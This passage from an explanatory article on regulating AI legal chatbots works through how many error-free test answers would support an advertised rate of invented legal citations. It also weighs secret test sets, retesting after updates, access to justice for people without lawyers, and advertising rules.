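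NIST's new testing programme keeps its test data from developers. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* reports that providers who submit a model will learn how it compares with others on the same measures. A group of bar regulators could run a legal test in the same way.

None of this guidance sets a pass mark for legal products. NAAIMES (2026), a guide to automated evaluations from an international network of government AI testers, explicitly leaves out how to interpret results. The legal regulator has to decide which errors are acceptable for a particular use, and how many.

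### How many answers prove a rate of 0.1%?

Suppose the provider supports its claim of "fewer than one answer in 1,000" with a test of 200 answers, none of which contained an invented authority. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in n independent answers is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with a clean result, at 95% confidence, is the one for which that chance is 5%:

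p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 200 answers, p is about 1.5%, as it was for DescrybeLM's perfect score, so the error-free test is compatible with an error rate fifteen times the advertised one. Dividing 3 by the number of answers gives a quick approximation, which here is also 1.5%.

To support 0.1%, the provider needs 2,995 answers without an error. If the testers find an error, the claim may still be true, but the test has to be larger:

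| Answers with an invented authority | Answers needed to support a rate below 1% | Answers needed to support a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 473 | 4,742 |
| 2 | 628 | 6,294 |

The provider must choose the sample size before the test. If it keeps adding answers until the figures look good, the 95% no longer holds. The answers must also be a random sample from the intended use, and each should respond to a different question.

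By the same calculation, Pieces would have needed about 300,000 checked summaries without a severe hallucination to support its rate of one in 100,000.

Even a good product can fail such a test. If the tool's true rate is 0.05%, half the advertised maximum, it has only a 22% chance of producing 2,995 clean answers. At a true rate of 0.01%, the chance is 74%. A failed test therefore means that the provider has not yet shown its claim to be true, not that the claim is false. That is enough for a regulator to object to the advertisement, but not to call the product dangerous.

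The work is manageable if the claim covers only invented authorities. With five citations per answer, testers would have about 15,000 citations to look up, which takes 250 hours at one minute each. Checking whether each authority supports the answer might take 15 minutes per citation, or 3,750 hours in total, about two years' work for one lawyer. A provider could avoid most of this work by advertising an error rate below 1%, which needs only about 300 error-free answers.

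### What strict requirements cost

Secret questions prevent a provider from training on the test, but they make a bad result hard to contest. The answer key may be wrong, or a question may have two defensible answers. A provider that loses customers over a failed test should be able to see the questions it got wrong and challenge the marking before an independent lawyer. The regulator can then retire those questions. This is fairer than keeping everything secret, but someone has to pay for new questions.

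Results also go out of date. A provider may change the model, the search system or the database every few weeks, and an update can make a product worse, as Liu and colleagues found with ChatGPT's citations. Requiring providers to repeat a test of 3,000 answers after every update would be too expensive for many of them, and might discourage them from fixing known faults.

A smaller test can catch large changes. If an update raises the rate of answers that cite an invented authority from 0.1% to 1%, a random sample of 300 answers has a 95% chance of including at least one such answer. The same sample has a 26% chance of including one even if the rate is still 0.1%, so one such answer should lead to a larger test rather than an immediate ban.

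People who cannot afford a lawyer may be harmed most by losing access to legal chatbots. In 2022 the Legal Services Corporation, which funds civil legal aid in the United States, estimated that low-income Americans received no help or not enough help with 92% of their substantial civil legal problems. A tenant with an eviction hearing tomorrow may have only a search engine, or nothing, as an alternative to a chatbot. A tool that makes more mistakes than a lawyer could still leave that tenant better off, for example by explaining that missing the hearing may mean losing automatically.

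But a tenant without a lawyer is also less likely to notice a wrong deadline, and can lose a home because of it. Comparing the tool with no help at all is only useful if someone measures what happens to people with and without it. Utah has tried to collect such evidence. Since 2020 its Supreme Court has let some new types of legal provider operate under supervision while they report data on harm to their customers, such as bad legal outcomes. A regulator could do the same with an AI tool, starting with a few hundred users and low-stakes problems.

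Rules about advertising are less likely than a product ban to remove useful help. The order against DoNotPay lets the company keep selling its service as long as it doesn't make claims it cannot support. A legal aid charity could offer a chatbot for eviction cases without proving that the chatbot matches a lawyer, as long as the charity doesn't claim that it does. The charity should still test the deadlines the chatbot gives, because a tenant may act on them however the chatbot is advertised.
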